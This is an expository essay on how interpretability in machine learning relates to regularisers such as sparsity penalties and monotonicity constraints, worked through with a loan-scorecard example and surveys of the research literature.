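# Formal definitions of interpretability and their gap from machine learning regularisers

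## Regularisers, interpretability and the question left open in 2017

In machine learning, a regulariser is a penalty or hard constraint that a researcher adds to training to favour some models over others that fit the data about as well. One common regulariser penalises a model for every input variable it uses. Another requires that the output never fall when a given input rises. Statisticians developed regularisers mainly to get better predictions from limited data. Some also became known for making models interpretable, meaning roughly that a person can follow how the model reaches its outputs. In *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017) observed that researchers had yet to connect such regularisers formally with the science of human understanding and with the needs of real applications.

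### Training, penalties and constraints

A supervised model starts from past examples, each consisting of some measured inputs, called features, and a known outcome. A loss function assigns a number to the gap between a prediction and the outcome. Training is a search through a family of candidate functions for one with a small average loss on the examples. For n examples (xᵢ, yᵢ), a candidate f and a loss ℓ, that average is the training error:

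L(f) = (1/n) · Σᵢ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ)

People who use the model care about its average loss on new cases, which can be high even when the training error is low. The textbook chapter *Generalization* gives the extreme case of a family of functions so flexible that it contains a perfect fit for any set of outcomes, even randomly assigned ones. A perfect fit from such a family is no evidence of a real pattern. Overfitting means fitting the sample more closely than the process that generated it, and methods for reducing it are often called regularisation.

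A regulariser enters training in one of two ways. Let Ω(f) be some number computed from the model, such as how many features it uses. The penalised form is

minimise L(f) + λ · Ω(f), with λ ≥ 0

and the constrained form is

minimise L(f) subject to Ω(f) ≤ t.

In the penalised form, λ is how much extra loss the researcher will accept to reduce Ω by one unit. In the constrained form, t is the largest value Ω may take. A monotonicity requirement is also a constraint, since it limits the allowed functions to those that never fall as the input rises.

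For a linear model, which multiplies each feature by a coefficient and adds up the results, textbooks mostly use three choices of Ω. Best subset selection counts the non-zero coefficients, the lasso adds up their absolute values, and ridge regression adds up their squares. *A Closer Look at Sparse Regression*, a set of lecture notes by Ryan Tibshirani, works out the simplest case, with a single coefficient. Suppose its unpenalised estimate is 0.3 and λ is 0.5. The lasso subtracts λ and stops at zero, so the feature drops out. Ridge divides by 1 + 2λ, which leaves 0.15. An estimate of 2 becomes 1.5 under the lasso and 1 under ridge. Ridge therefore shrinks coefficients but almost never removes one, while the lasso produces sparsity, the property of having few active parts (here, features with non-zero coefficients).

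For the lasso and ridge, the penalised and constrained forms are equivalent in that every limit on coefficient size has a penalty weight that gives the same solution, although that weight depends on the data. This equivalence fails when the number of features is penalised or limited instead. Suppose the best models with one, two and three features have losses of 6, 5.5 and 3. A penalty of λ per feature selects the two-feature model over the one-feature model only if λ is at most 0.5, and over the three-feature model only if λ is at least 2.5, so no λ selects the two-feature model. Someone who wants exactly two features, perhaps because only two fit on a form, has to impose the limit directly.

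The lasso also shows how regularisers came to be credited with making models readable. Robert Tibshirani's *Regression Shrinkage and Selection via the Lasso* (1996) gave two reasons for being dissatisfied with ordinary least squares. The first was prediction accuracy, since unpenalised estimates vary a great deal from sample to sample, and shrinking them adds a little bias but can reduce variance by more. The second was interpretation, since an analyst facing many predictors would often like a smaller set with the strongest effects. In his example, on men about to undergo prostate surgery, the lasso kept three of eight clinical measures. He set the strength of the constraint using an estimate of prediction error, without measuring how well readers could use the resulting model. His summary says that the method sets some coefficients to exactly zero and "hence gives interpretable models".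 He supported the accuracy claim with simulations, but for interpretability he relied only on this inference from the zero coefficients.

### A loan scorecard

Credit scoring offers an example small enough to check by hand. Lenders must tell applicants clearly why they refused a loan, as Chen, Lin and colleagues (2021) point out in *A Holistic Approach to Interpretability in Financial Lending*. In *When Do Data-Driven Systems Exhibit the Capability to Infer?*, Poretschkin (2026), working with Tabea Naeven, built two scorecards from a public dataset of 150,000 borrowers to predict whether a payment would be at least 90 days overdue. Both cards use logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum of features into a probability, and convert the weights into whole points. The running example uses four features from the hand-built card.

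| Feature | Points by value | Expected effect of a higher value on risk |
|---|---|---|
| Credit utilisation (balances on cards and personal credit lines, divided by their limits) | up to 0.1: 26; to 0.3: 16; to 0.6: 0; to 0.9: −15; above: −27 | raises it |
| Monthly income | up to 3,000: −3; to 5,000: −2; to 7,000: 0; to 10,000: 2; above: 5; not stated: 2 | lowers it |
| Payments 30–59 days late in the last two years | none: 8; one: −14; two or more: −29 | raises it |
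| Payments 90 or more days late | none: 6; one or more: −35 | raises it |

An extra 20 points doubles the odds that the borrower will not default. The first time an applicant makes a payment 30–59 days late, their points fall from 8 to −14, and this loss of 22 points cuts those odds to slightly less than half. The data also contain a debt ratio (monthly debt payments and living costs divided by gross income), which a lender might add to such a card.

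The hand-built card uses both kinds of regulariser. Poretschkin admitted a feature only if its predictive value passed a threshold, and required the points for each feature to only rise or only fall across its bands, apart from special cases such as unstated income. The stated reason for the second rule is transparency. Chen and colleagues treat such monotonicity as a legal requirement for lending models, whereas Poretschkin, writing about European law, describes it as established good practice.

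The second card was built semi-automatically, with a decision tree choosing the bands, and splits stated income into eight bands instead of five. On borrowers held back for testing, the two cards were almost equally good at ranking risk. The chance that a randomly chosen good borrower outscored a randomly chosen defaulter was about 0.852 for the semi-automated card and 0.850 for the manual one. The gap was wider on average precision, a measure more sensitive to the rare defaulters, at 0.374 against 0.360. A regulariser has its effect in cases like this, where several models predict about equally well and the choice between them has to depend on something other than accuracy. Neither score measures whether five income bands really are easier for a loan officer than eight.

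### What the word meant

Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, surveyed how machine learning papers used the word "interpretability" and concluded that it "has no formal technical meaning". Researchers routinely declared their models interpretable without further argument. Lipton reasoned that either everyone agreed on a definition that nobody had written down or the term was ill-defined, and the variety of motives and model properties he found suggested the latter. Three years later, Murdoch, Singh and colleagues (2019), in *Interpretable machine learning*, still called interpretability "a broad, poorly defined concept".

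Lipton did isolate some narrower ideas, including simulatability, which recurs throughout the later literature. Simulatability is how well, and how fast, a person can work out what a model will output for a given input. In his strict version, the person takes the input and the model's parameters and steps through every calculation in reasonable time. By this standard, a lasso model with few coefficients looks better than a dense one. He noticed that the idea can refer to either the size of the whole model or the work needed for one prediction, and that these can differ. The loan card, for instance, has 16 entries, but scoring one applicant takes only four look-ups and a short sum. The difference is far greater in large decision trees. Lipton also declined to call any family of models inherently interpretable, because a linear model with enough features, or a long enough list of rules, may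 be harder to follow than a compact neural network.

A year later, Doshi-Velez and Kim informally defined interpretability as "the ability to explain or to present in understandable terms to a human". They acknowledged that explanation still had no formal definition, so their definition depends on two undefined words, "explain" and "understandable". Their more substantial contribution was an account of when people need interpretability.

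### Why anyone needs it

Many systems do not need to be interpretable. People use postal sorting machines without explanations because errors have minor consequences or because long use has shown that the machines work. Doshi-Velez and Kim argued that the need for interpretability arises when people have formalised a problem incompletely, so that the objective leaves out something that matters and optimising or testing against it cannot address the omission.

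Doshi-Velez and Kim distinguished this incompleteness from uncertainty. A lender with few past borrowers will estimate default risk imprecisely, but can quantify that imprecision statistically. Fairness is harder to formalise, because the notion may be too abstract to encode in full, and a scoring model that protects known groups may still have biases that nobody thought of. Their other cases include safety, where no one can list every way a complex system might fail, and proxy objectives, as when a clinical system optimises cholesterol control and ignores whether patients will keep to the treatment. In such cases an explanation gives a person the chance to notice what the formal problem left out. Lipton had attributed the demand for interpretability to much the same problem, a mismatch between the training objective and what matters in use.

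If the argument is right, a regularisation penalty offered as a measure of interpretability is itself a formal objective, introduced to help with matters that people could not formalise, and it can also be incomplete. A card with four features may be short and still unfair if one of them stands in for something the lender meant to exclude. The penalty therefore needs an outside check, which the evaluation scheme in the same paper is meant to provide.

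### Three levels of evaluation

The most demanding level is application-grounded evaluation, in which real users do the real task, meaning whatever they must do with the model or its explanation. For the loan card, a loan officer might try to find wrongly refused applicants, or an auditor might check that age, which Poretschkin left out on ethical grounds, plays no part. Doshi-Velez and Kim suggested comparing the result with how much human-written explanations help people at the same task. Such experiments directly test what matters, which is how well people do the real task, but they are slow and expensive.

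Human-grounded evaluation still uses human participants but simplifies the task, so that lay people can stand in for experts. The experimenter may show participants two explanations and ask which is better, or show them an explanation and an input and ask what the model will output, which measures simulatability. In a harder variant, participants must say what would have to change for the model to give a different answer, which is the problem a refused applicant faces.

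Functionally-grounded evaluation involves no people. Instead of measuring human understanding, the researcher computes a proxy from the model alone, such as the number of features in a scorecard or the depth of a decision tree, and reports that the new method scores better on it. Once the proxy is fixed, the remaining task is an optimisation problem, often a hard one, of the kind machine learning researchers are well equipped to tackle.

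This last level depends on evidence from the others. Doshi-Velez and Kim wrote that it suits regularisers that have "already been validated", for example in human-grounded experiments. Their sample experiment, showing that one method yields sparser models than another, likewise requires someone to have first shown with people that the regulariser is appropriate. They allowed exceptions for immature methods and for cases where human experiments would be unethical. Outside these exceptions, a paper reporting equal accuracy with half the features has shown that its algorithm optimises well, but any claim about interpretability needs support from an earlier study with people. It is also unclear how widely one validation applies. Doshi-Velez and Kim asked how one would compare a model sparse in features with a model sparse in prototypes, meaning typical past cases, when a single prototype can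 hold far more information than a single feature.

Researchers have mostly not followed the scheme. Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, had a language model classify 617 explainability papers from three leading machine learning conferences in 2023 and 2024. Only 11% formally defined what the explanation was meant to achieve, and 11% included a user study, while 56% claimed to test how accurately an explanation reflects what the model computes, known as faithfulness. These percentages are approximate, because only 25 of the language model's answers were checked, and 88% of those were right. The sample also leaves out human–computer interaction venues, where user studies are more common. But *Evaluation Cards for XAI Metrics* (2026), which reviews eleven surveys of the field, finds the same reliance on proxies. Moshkovitz and colleagues want researchers to treat the value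 of a property like sparsity as a hypothesis to test for each task, which is close to what Doshi-Velez and Kim asked for nine years earlier.

### The missing links

Doshi-Velez and Kim ended by noting that many questions remained about how to create "formal links" between applications, the science of human understanding and traditional machine learning regularisers. Three such links are possible, one between each pair.

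One open question is whether a regulariser that reduces the number of features on a scorecard helps a loan officer work out scores faster or with fewer mistakes. Doshi-Velez and Kim hypothesised that the relevant factors include the number of cognitive chunks in an explanation and whether the chunks combine monotonically. A cognitive chunk is a unit of information that a person handles as one item, so its size depends on the person. An experienced officer may treat "bad payment history" as one item, while an applicant sees two separate counts.

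Another gap lies between understanding a model and using it for a real task. An officer who can reproduce every score won't necessarily catch more wrongful refusals. The two authors proposed filling in a large matrix of real tasks and methods to find out which methods help with which tasks.

For either link to count as formal, someone has to state it precisely enough that an experiment could refute it. Write P(f; U, T) for the performance of user U on task T with model f. A formal link is then a claim of the type

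if Ω(f) ≤ t, then P(f; U, T) ≥ p.

An example with invented numbers is that a trained loan officer will compute the right score within a minute in 95% of cases if the scorecard has at most five features. U is a user model, which formally specifies the functions, concepts and amount of computation that the person is assumed to manage. For the loan officer, it might include adding small whole numbers and knowing what credit utilisation is, but not evaluating a logarithm. No one can test such a claim unless it specifies U and T, and "sparse models are interpretable" specifies neither.

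The remaining link, from regulariser to application, does not follow from the other two, because a regulariser changes the model's predictions as well as its readability. Leaving debt ratio off the card gives the officer less to read, but it also changes who gets a loan. A monotonicity rule might prevent an absurd refusal even if no one looks at the card. If lending decisions improve after such a change, the reason could be that the officer understood the card better or that the predictions changed, and recording only the final decisions would not show which.

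## Sparsity: what is counted, and when few parts do not make a model clear

Poretschkin's hand-built loan card has four features and sixteen point values, so a limit of five parts would admit it if the limit applied to features but exclude it if it applied to point values. "Sparse" can refer to any of several counts, and researchers usually choose one based on the type of model. *Optimal Explanations of Linear Models* (Bertsimas, Jaillet and colleagues, 2019) lists non-zero coefficients for linear models, splits for decision trees and depth for rule lists among the common proxies.

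### What can be counted

A linear model gives each feature j a weight wⱼ. A decision tree asks yes-or-no questions about a case, called splits, until the case reaches a leaf, which holds the prediction. A prototype model compares a new case with stored examples and predicts from the closest matches.

| Measure | Definition | What it ignores |
|---|---|---|
| Non-zero weights (L0) | number of features j with wⱼ ≠ 0 | how large the weights are |
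| Total absolute weight (L1) | sum of the absolute values of all wⱼ | how many weights share the total |
| Tree nodes | number of splits, or of splits plus leaves; k two-way splits give k + 1 leaves and 2k + 1 nodes | how many different features the splits use |
| Path length | number of splits between the top of the tree and the leaf that a given case reaches; depth is the longest path | the rest of the tree |
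| Distinct features | number of inputs someone must measure to make a prediction | how the model combines them |
| Prototypes | number of stored examples | how many values describe each example |

Unlike the others, L1 measures size instead of number. If a model gives income in dollars a weight of 0.0005, recording income in thousands of dollars changes the weight to 0.5. The predictions and the L0 count stay the same, but income's contribution to L1 grows a thousandfold, so analysts rescale features to a common spread before fitting a lasso. They accept L1's dependence on units because L0 is hard to minimise. Thirty features have over a billion subsets, whereas the L1 problem is convex, so a search that keeps moving downhill ends at a best solution. Zou and Hastie (2005), in *Regularization and variable selection via the elastic net*, add that best subset selection gives extremely variable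 results because it either keeps a feature or drops it entirely.

### The argument from few items

The usual argument for sparsity is that people can handle only a few items at once and a sparse model has few items, so people handle sparse models better. Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse and Faithful Explanations Without Sparse Models*, support the first premise with George Miller's 1956 estimate of seven items, plus or minus two.

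Miller's estimate is an upper limit on how much people can hold in mind, so it does not fully support the conclusion. It implies no gain from cutting a model from forty features to thirty, which is still far above the limit, or from five to three, since five is already below it. An officer who adds up points from a printed card also has to hold only a running total in mind, not every feature.

The second premise supports the conclusion only if "item" means the same thing in both premises. Miller's items are cognitive chunks, while a training algorithm counts weights or splits. Even if the two coincide, the conclusion holds only if someone who can take in every part will also read each part correctly. User studies of model size test the conclusion as a whole, but small worked examples are enough to show where the premises fail.

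### Two counts, opposite rankings

One decision tree for loans has seven splits, all on credit utilisation and monthly income. Another has three splits, one each on utilisation, income and payments 90 days late. The second tree is sparser if we count splits (three against seven), but the first is sparser if we count distinct features (two against three).

Which count matters depends on the person. An applicant who must document every figure on the form would prefer the tree with two features, while a trainee who must memorise the lender's whole policy would probably prefer the one with three splits. Path length matters more to an officer handling one applicant, and it need not exceed three splits in either tree.

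Adding the counts together still requires a choice about how to weight them. If each split takes a reader effort a and each feature takes effort b, the first tree takes 7a + 2b and the second 3a + 3b, so the first is simpler whenever b is more than 4a. Whether learning about a new feature takes more effort than following four extra splits depends on the reader and cannot be determined from the trees alone. Räz (2022), in *ML Interpretability*, found the same difficulty in multivariate adaptive regression splines, an existing method that builds a model from sums and products of bent straight lines. The method's complexity score increases with both variables and splits, and Räz notes that no theory determines their relative weights.

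A similar conflict arises in linear models with interactions, which are products of features that let the effect of one depend on another. As *Univariate-Guided Interaction Modeling* (2025) points out, the model X₁ + X₂ + X₁X₂ has three non-zero weights but needs only two measurements. *A lasso for hierarchical interactions* (2012) calls the first count parameter sparsity and the second practical sparsity, and shows how much they can differ. A model with four features and their six pairwise products has ten non-zero weights and needs four measurements, while a model with ten products of pairs that share no features has the same number of weights but needs twenty measurements.

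One reply is structured sparsity, which restricts which parts may appear together as well as how many there are. Under strong hierarchy, a product may enter the model only if both its features also enter on their own. The ten unrelated products would then bring in twenty more weights, so a model with a limited number of weights tends to reuse the same few features. The lasso penalty does not depend on which parts appear together. Hierarchy therefore favours a low count of distinct features, which is the count that matters to the person who has to collect the data.

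### Ten parts or one

A model that predicts a household's monthly spending as the sum of ten bills, y = x₁ + … + x₁₀, has ten non-zero weights. If the dataset also contains a column t for the total, the model y = t makes identical predictions with one non-zero weight, and the L1 norm of the weights falls from 10 to 1. Rescaling each column to a standard deviation of 1 narrows that gap but doesn't close it. If the bills vary independently and each already has a standard deviation of 1, the weight on the rescaled total is √10, or about 3.2.

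The loan card has a lower feature count because it treats credit utilisation, which combines several balances and limits, as one feature. Taken far enough, combining inputs this way makes the count meaningless, because any function f, even a neural network with a million weights, has just one part if "the value of f" is an admissible feature. A limit on the number of features therefore restricts complexity only after someone has decided which features the model may use.

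The obvious reply is to admit only meaningful features, which the intended reader can name and check. For most people, "total monthly bills" would qualify, but the output of a neural network would not. This is sensible, but we can then no longer compute sparsity from the model alone, because the list of admissible features comes from the user model. The restriction can also reduce accuracy. Lipton warned that linear models often need heavily engineered features to match the accuracy of complex ones, and those features may be hard to interpret.

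Which version is better also depends on the task. The total is best for someone who wants to predict the output, but an auditor who must check that medical bills play no part in a decision needs to see all ten.

### Choosing between near-copies

Suppose a lender records each applicant's income twice, from the application form and from a payslip, and the two columns agree exactly. If the best total weight on income is 2, weights of (2, 0), (1, 1) and (0, 2) all give the same predictions and have the same L1 penalty of 2. Their squares add up to 4, 2 and 4, so ridge regression gives the equal split. Zou and Hastie proved in general that, when features are identical, every division of the total that does not mix signs is equally good under the lasso, while a penalty that includes squares forces the weights to be equal.

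Real copies usually differ a little. If payslip income differs from stated income by a few dollars for some borrowers, the lasso typically has a single best solution, but those small differences can determine which solution that is. Zou and Hastie observed that among highly correlated features the lasso tends to keep one, and that the choice is arbitrary. A new sample of borrowers could reverse the choice, and the lender would then attribute refusals to stated income one year and to payslip income the next. Both models are equally short, and an officer could work out their predictions equally well, but it would be wrong to infer from either that the missing feature does not matter.

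Two short lists of features can predict about equally well and have little in common. This matters in biology, where lists of selected genes or proteins guide further research. In *Univariate-Guided Sparse Regression*, Chatterjee, Hastie and Tibshirani (2025) applied the lasso and their own variant, uniLasso, to 559 biomarkers measured on 81 people, most of them cancer patients. The lasso selected 12 biomarkers and made four errors on the test samples, while uniLasso selected nine and made three. Only two biomarkers were on both lists. Because the comparison is between two methods, it does not measure how much either list would change with new patients.

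Zou and Hastie's remedy, the elastic net, adds a squared penalty with weight λ₂ to the lasso. In its basic form, and for two features whose coefficients have the same sign, the gap between the coefficients, divided by the summed absolute outcomes, is at most √(2(1 − ρ))/λ₂, where ρ is the correlation between the features. With ρ = 0.99 and λ₂ = 1 this limit is about 0.14, and it shrinks to zero as the features become identical. Both copies now stay in the model, which makes the selection more stable but raises the feature count. The group lasso, another form of structured sparsity, penalises features in groups and keeps or drops each group together. A reader can then treat the two columns as one item called "income", but only if someone knew beforehand that they belonged together.

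### A weight on a feature that carries no signal

A lender wants to know an applicant's household debt, z. The bank reports only total debt, x₁ = z + d, where d is debt from a side business, and a separate record gives the business debt alone, x₂ = d. Suppose that household and business debt are independent, so x₂ by itself gives no information about z. The only linear model of the two features that recovers z exactly is x₁ − x₂. This model is very simple, with weights of 1 and −1. But a reader who took the weights as a guide to relevance would wrongly conclude both that business debt is as informative about household debt as total debt is, and that people with more business debt have less household debt.

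In *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013) used the same equations to warn brain researchers. In their version, x₁ is a sensor that picks up a brain signal mixed with a heartbeat, and x₂ picks up only the heartbeat. They worried that a surgeon might decide where to cut by looking at a classifier's weights. Statisticians call a feature like x₂ a suppressor variable, since the model uses it to cancel noise in another feature.

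A sparsity penalty does not reliably remove suppressors, because they improve predictions. Scale both kinds of debt to mean 0 and variance 1, and minimise the mean squared error plus λ(|w₁| + |w₂|). For λ below 2/3 the solution is

w₁ = 1 − λ, w₂ = −(1 − 3λ/2).

At λ = 0.2 the weights are 0.8 and −0.7. The lasso drops business debt only when λ reaches 2/3, and by then the error has risen from zero to 5/9 of the variance of z.

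Haufe and colleagues also simulated brain recordings in which they knew where the signal was. The weights of an unpenalised classifier had a correlation of 0.44 with the true pattern. A lasso penalty raised this to 0.65 and a ridge penalty to 0.76, but all the classifiers still put large weights on an area with no signal. These results suggest that penalties brought the weights closer to the true pattern without removing the misleading ones, which is a milder conclusion than the paper's own, that regularisation cannot make such weights more interpretable.

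Their remedy for linear models is to multiply the weights by the covariance matrix of the features and divide by the variance of the output. In the debt example the matrix has rows (2, 1) and (1, 1), and multiplying it by the weights (1, −1) gives (1, 0), which correctly places all the signal in x₁. In the simulation the transformed weights had correlations of at least 0.96 with the true pattern. The transformed weights show where the signal appears in the data, but they don't describe how the model computes its output, which still depends on the original weights.

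In a later paper, *Explainable AI needs formalization* (2024), Haufe, Wilming and colleagues ask researchers to define formally what would make an explanation correct. They offer one necessary condition, the statistical association property. A method has this property if every feature it marks as important is statistically associated with the outcome. Reading importance directly from weights fails this test in the debt example, and so do many popular methods for explaining complex models. Haufe and colleagues accept that sparse models leave fewer features to investigate, but add that a non-zero weight may still belong to a suppressor. A hiring model might give sex a weight to remove its influence from another measurement, and an auditor could not tell this from the weight alone.

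The condition suits some tasks better than others. An engineer deciding which data feeds to switch off needs x₂ on the list of important features, because the predictions get much worse without it. *cc-Shapley* (2026) similarly notes that combinations of variables can carry information that none of the variables carries alone. It also notes that published definitions of a suppressor partly contradict one another, and proposes a causal definition that also covers some informative features.

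A coefficient can have a misleading sign even when every feature is informative. Bertsimas and colleagues give a model that predicts a child's age as 2.12 times height minus 0.94 times weight, both standardised. Heavier children are older on average, but height and weight have a correlation of 0.9, and the coefficient on weight turns negative once height is in the model. They treat an explanation as a series of models, each changing one coefficient, and show that the shortest series has as many steps as the model has non-zero coefficients. The number of steps is the same whichever feature comes first, but the errors differ. Adding height first lowers the squared error from 2.04 to 1.13, and adding weight then lowers it to 0.25, whereas adding weight first raises it to 4.74. They therefore propose scoring an explanation by a weighted sum of the errors at each step, with sparsity as a limiting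 case.

Chatterjee and colleagues designed uniLasso to rule out such reversals. It first fits the outcome to each feature separately, then combines these fits using a lasso whose multipliers cannot be negative. Each feature therefore either keeps the sign it has on its own or drops out of the model. In simulations with 300 cases and 1,000 features, uniLasso used about 15 features and had an error of 0.59, while the lasso used 54 and had an error of 0.55. *Univariate-Guided Sparse Regression for Biobank-Scale High-Dimensional Omics Data* (2025) likewise treats the number of sign reversals as a measure of how hard a lasso model is to interpret. But the reversed sign is sometimes correct. When Chatterjee and colleagues simulated a feature whose true coefficient had the opposite sign to its association with the outcome, uniLasso's error was about twice the lasso's. They reply that users would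 notice the problem from poor cross-validation results. In the debt example, business debt has a slope of zero when fitted alone, so with enough data uniLasso would leave it out and at least half the variance would remain unexplained.

### What makes linear models and trees readable

Anyone can work out what x₁ − x₂ will output, but readers can make mistakes when they use the formula to learn about debt. Räz calls the first understanding of a model and the second understanding with a model, and restricts his account to the first. He also sets aside the instability of feature selection, which affects what people can learn about the world from a model. He asks instead what allows a person to grasp the function that a trained model computes. By his criteria, which he borrows from the philosophy of science, a person grasps a function if they can reason about how the output would respond to a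 changed input, or anticipate the function's general behaviour without calculating.

Linear models do well on these criteria because of the form of the function. Each weight gives the effect of one feature, the effects add up, and a given change in the input has the same effect everywhere. Someone who learns what an extra 1,000 in income does to one applicant's score knows what it does to everyone's. A tree's behaviour in one region gives no information about its behaviour in the next, so a reader has to understand first how the tree divides up the cases and then which value it assigns to each region. Small trees are readable because each region can be described briefly by the answers that lead to it.

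Räz looks for a mathematical property that might explain both cases but finds none. Small trees are generally not linear, smooth, continuous or monotone, and the only functions in both families are constants. He identifies at least four dimensions that matter: the number of inputs, the size of the model, the shape of each variable's individual effect, and the complexity of the interactions. Sparsity mainly concerns the first two. He doubts that the dimensions can be combined into a single score, since a small tree can contain interactions among many variables and still be easy to follow.

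Unlike Lipton, Räz considers such variety harmless. He compares it to mathematical proof, where different theorems need different methods but anyone competent can check each proof. His account implies, however, that four weights and four splits are not comparable quantities, so a numerical limit cannot carry over from one kind of model to another. He argues from the form of the functions, but an experiment could test whether readers find them as graspable as he supposes, because his criteria describe things that people can or cannot do.

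### Short reasons from large models

A refused applicant may have no use for the whole model, even a small one. Sun and colleagues argue that people care about the decisions made about themselves, so the explanation of each decision should be sparse even if the model is not. Their measure, the Sparse Explanation Value (SEV), compares an applicant with a reference, such as a typical accepted applicant. SEV⁻ is the smallest number of the applicant's values that one must replace with reference values to reverse the refusal. SEV⁺ is the smallest number of reference values that one must replace with the applicant's values to cause a refusal.

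The loan card can illustrate both, with an invented pass mark of 20 points. The reference applicant has utilisation below 0.1, an income of 6,000 and no late payments, and scores 26 + 0 + 8 + 6 = 40. A second applicant has utilisation above 0.9, an income of 2,500 and one payment 30–59 days late, and scores −27 − 3 − 14 + 6 = −38. Giving the reference applicant the second one's utilisation lowers the score to −13, which is a refusal, so SEV⁺ is 1. Changing the second applicant's utilisation to the reference value raises the score only to 15. Changing the late payment record as well raises it to 37, so SEV⁻ is 2. Both explanations are faithful because they come from running the model itself, not an approximation to it.

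Sun and colleagues found low SEV values in ordinary models. On a German credit dataset with 20 features, a non-sparse ridge-penalised model had an average SEV⁺ of 1.00 and an average SEV⁻ of 1.74, and a small neural network had 1.04 and 1.58. On census data for predicting income, a lasso-penalised model with 88% of its coefficients at zero had an average SEV⁺ of 1.95, while models trained directly for low SEV⁺ reached 1.00 with no zero coefficients and almost no loss of accuracy. A model's decisions can therefore have short explanations even when the model is not sparse. However, the training changes the decision rule. In a lending model where SEV⁺ is always 1, everyone who is refused has at least one value that would be enough on its own to get the reference applicant refused, and a lender might or might not want such a rule.

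The measure depends on the choice of reference and treats features as if they could change one at a time. In the debt example, repaying a business loan lowers x₁ and x₂ together and leaves the output unchanged, yet SEV⁻ could count a change in x₂ alone as a remedy. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that causal links between features can invalidate such changes, and that avoiding them requires knowing the causal structure.

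Some features also make poor reasons because nobody can change them. When Sun and colleagues excluded age and sex from explanations of a model that predicts reoffending, 34% of the people it flagged had no explanation left. Retraining reduced that share to about 3% and lowered accuracy from 0.68 to 0.65. They warn that such exclusions may hide a model's biases. A model can use age even when a short explanation omits it, so an auditor checking for age would still have to examine the whole model.

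## Monotonicity and other limits on a function's shape

A loan card with only four features would still be awkward to use if the points for income rose, fell and rose again as income increased. Räz therefore lists the shape of each variable's effect separately from the number of variables. Monotonicity, a common restriction on shape, rules out such reversals.

### What monotonicity requires

With one input, a function f never falls if f(x) ≤ f(x′) whenever x ≤ x′. The output may stay flat over part of the range. With several inputs, write a ≤ b when no feature has a higher value in case a than in case b. The function is monotone if

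a ≤ b implies f(a) ≤ f(b).

We only need to check one feature at a time, holding the others fixed, because we can turn a into b by raising the features one after another. If the output should fall as a feature rises, as the loan card's points do when credit utilisation rises, we first reverse the sign of that feature. A function that meets the condition for only some of its features is partially monotone.

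Monotonicity does not determine how a model ranks two cases when each is better on a different feature. If one applicant has a higher income and another has fewer late payments, a monotone model may rank either first.

Monotonicity is easy to confuse with linearity, additivity and smoothness. A linear function gives each feature a constant effect. An additive function is a sum of separate functions, one per feature, so no feature changes the effect of another. A smooth function has no jumps or sharp bends. The examples below take inputs between 0 and 10, except for the loan card.

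| Function | Monotone | Additive | Linear | Smooth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2x₁ + x₂ | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Points on the loan card | yes, apart from unstated income | yes | no | no |
| x₁ · x₂ | yes | no | no | yes |
| (x₁ − 5)² + x₂ | no | yes | no | yes |

A smoothness penalty can favour a non-monotone function over a monotone one. *An Interpretable Deep Learning Model for General Insurance Pricing* (Laub, Pho and Wong, 2025) penalises roughness by adding up |s(xᵢ₊₁) − 2s(xᵢ) + s(xᵢ₋₁)| / h² over evenly spaced points a distance h apart, where s is the effect of one feature. With h = 1, the values 0, 0, 3, 3, which never fall, have a penalty of 3 + 3 = 6, while the values 0, 1, 1, 0, which rise and then fall, have a penalty of 1 + 1 = 2.

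### How training enforces it

To make a linear model monotone in an input, the learner only has to restrict the sign of that input's coefficient. A neural network is guaranteed to be monotone if all its weights are zero or positive and no unit's output falls as its input rises, because adding or composing nondecreasing functions gives another nondecreasing function. This condition is stricter than necessary, since some networks with negative weights are also monotone.

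If a decision tree's predictions must not fall as income rises, the learner can reject any split on income that would give the high-income side the lower prediction. But a later split could still create a leaf with a very low prediction on that side. The learner therefore also has to pass limits down the tree, for example that no leaf on the high-income side may predict less than 10 and no leaf on the low-income side more than 10.

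Laub and colleagues use a lattice, which is a grid of adjustable values with interpolation between them. For a single feature, this is a line through a row of points. For two features, let λ(a, b) be the value at level a of one feature and level b of the other. The model never falls in the first feature if

λ(a + 1, b) − λ(a, b) ≥ 0 for all a and b.

The lattice is trained by projected gradient descent, which takes an ordinary training step and then moves the lattice values to the nearest ones that satisfy the constraints. If a step leaves the values 1, 4, 2 along a row, the nearest sequence that never falls is 1, 3, 3.

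A researcher can instead add a penalty for each place where the function decreases. Laub and colleagues point out that this does not guarantee monotonicity, since a decrease that improves the fit by more than its penalty stays in the model.

### Domain knowledge and fairness

Researchers impose monotonicity because the real relationship is monotone, because fairness or the law requires it, or because people find monotone models easier to understand, often without distinguishing between these reasons. Laub and colleagues class monotonicity as a practical requirement, separate from interpretability requirements such as sparsity, but add that it can improve interpretability and acceptance. In their example, a driver with a worse bonus-malus score, which insurers base on past claims, should generally pay a higher premium. Monotonicity makes that premium easier for an actuary to defend, but the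 customer may still not understand how the model calculated it.

The appeal to domain knowledge can be tested. In *Comprehensible Knowledge-Discovery in Databases*, Pazzani, Mani and Shankle (1997) used a program to learn rules from patient records in an Alzheimer's disease registry. The rules detected mild impairment from age, sex, education and answers to two standard cognitive tests. In some rules, wrong answers counted as signs of health. One rule classified patients as normal if they had more than five years of education and knew neither the date nor the name of a nearby street.

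Pazzani and colleagues then let the program consider only conditions that pointed in the expected direction. Over 50 random splits of the data, accuracy was 90.7% with the constraints and 90.6% without them. The unconstrained rule lists averaged 4.65 conditions, of which 2.13 pointed the wrong way. Pazzani and colleagues suggest that chance patterns account for some of these, because each added condition leaves fewer patients to learn from. Several conditions are also often about equally informative, so the program can avoid the wrong-way ones without losing accuracy.

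Reversing every constraint lowered accuracy to 88.1%, which was still higher than the 86.7% achieved by a standard decision-tree learner. A lender who got the direction of a constraint wrong might therefore not notice from test accuracy alone.

Fairness can justify a constraint that reduces accuracy. Applicants could reasonably object to a model that would have approved their loan if they had made one more late payment, whatever the data showed. The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's *§ 1002.6 Rules concerning evaluation of applications* limits the shape for one feature, age. A lender may use age in a statistically sound scoring system, but applicants aged 62 or over must get at least as many points as the most favoured younger group. A scorecard could give 10 points to people under 30, 25 to people aged 30–49 and 15 to people aged 50–61, as long as older applicants got 25 or more.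 The points would then rise, fall and rise again, so the rule restricts the shape without requiring monotonicity.

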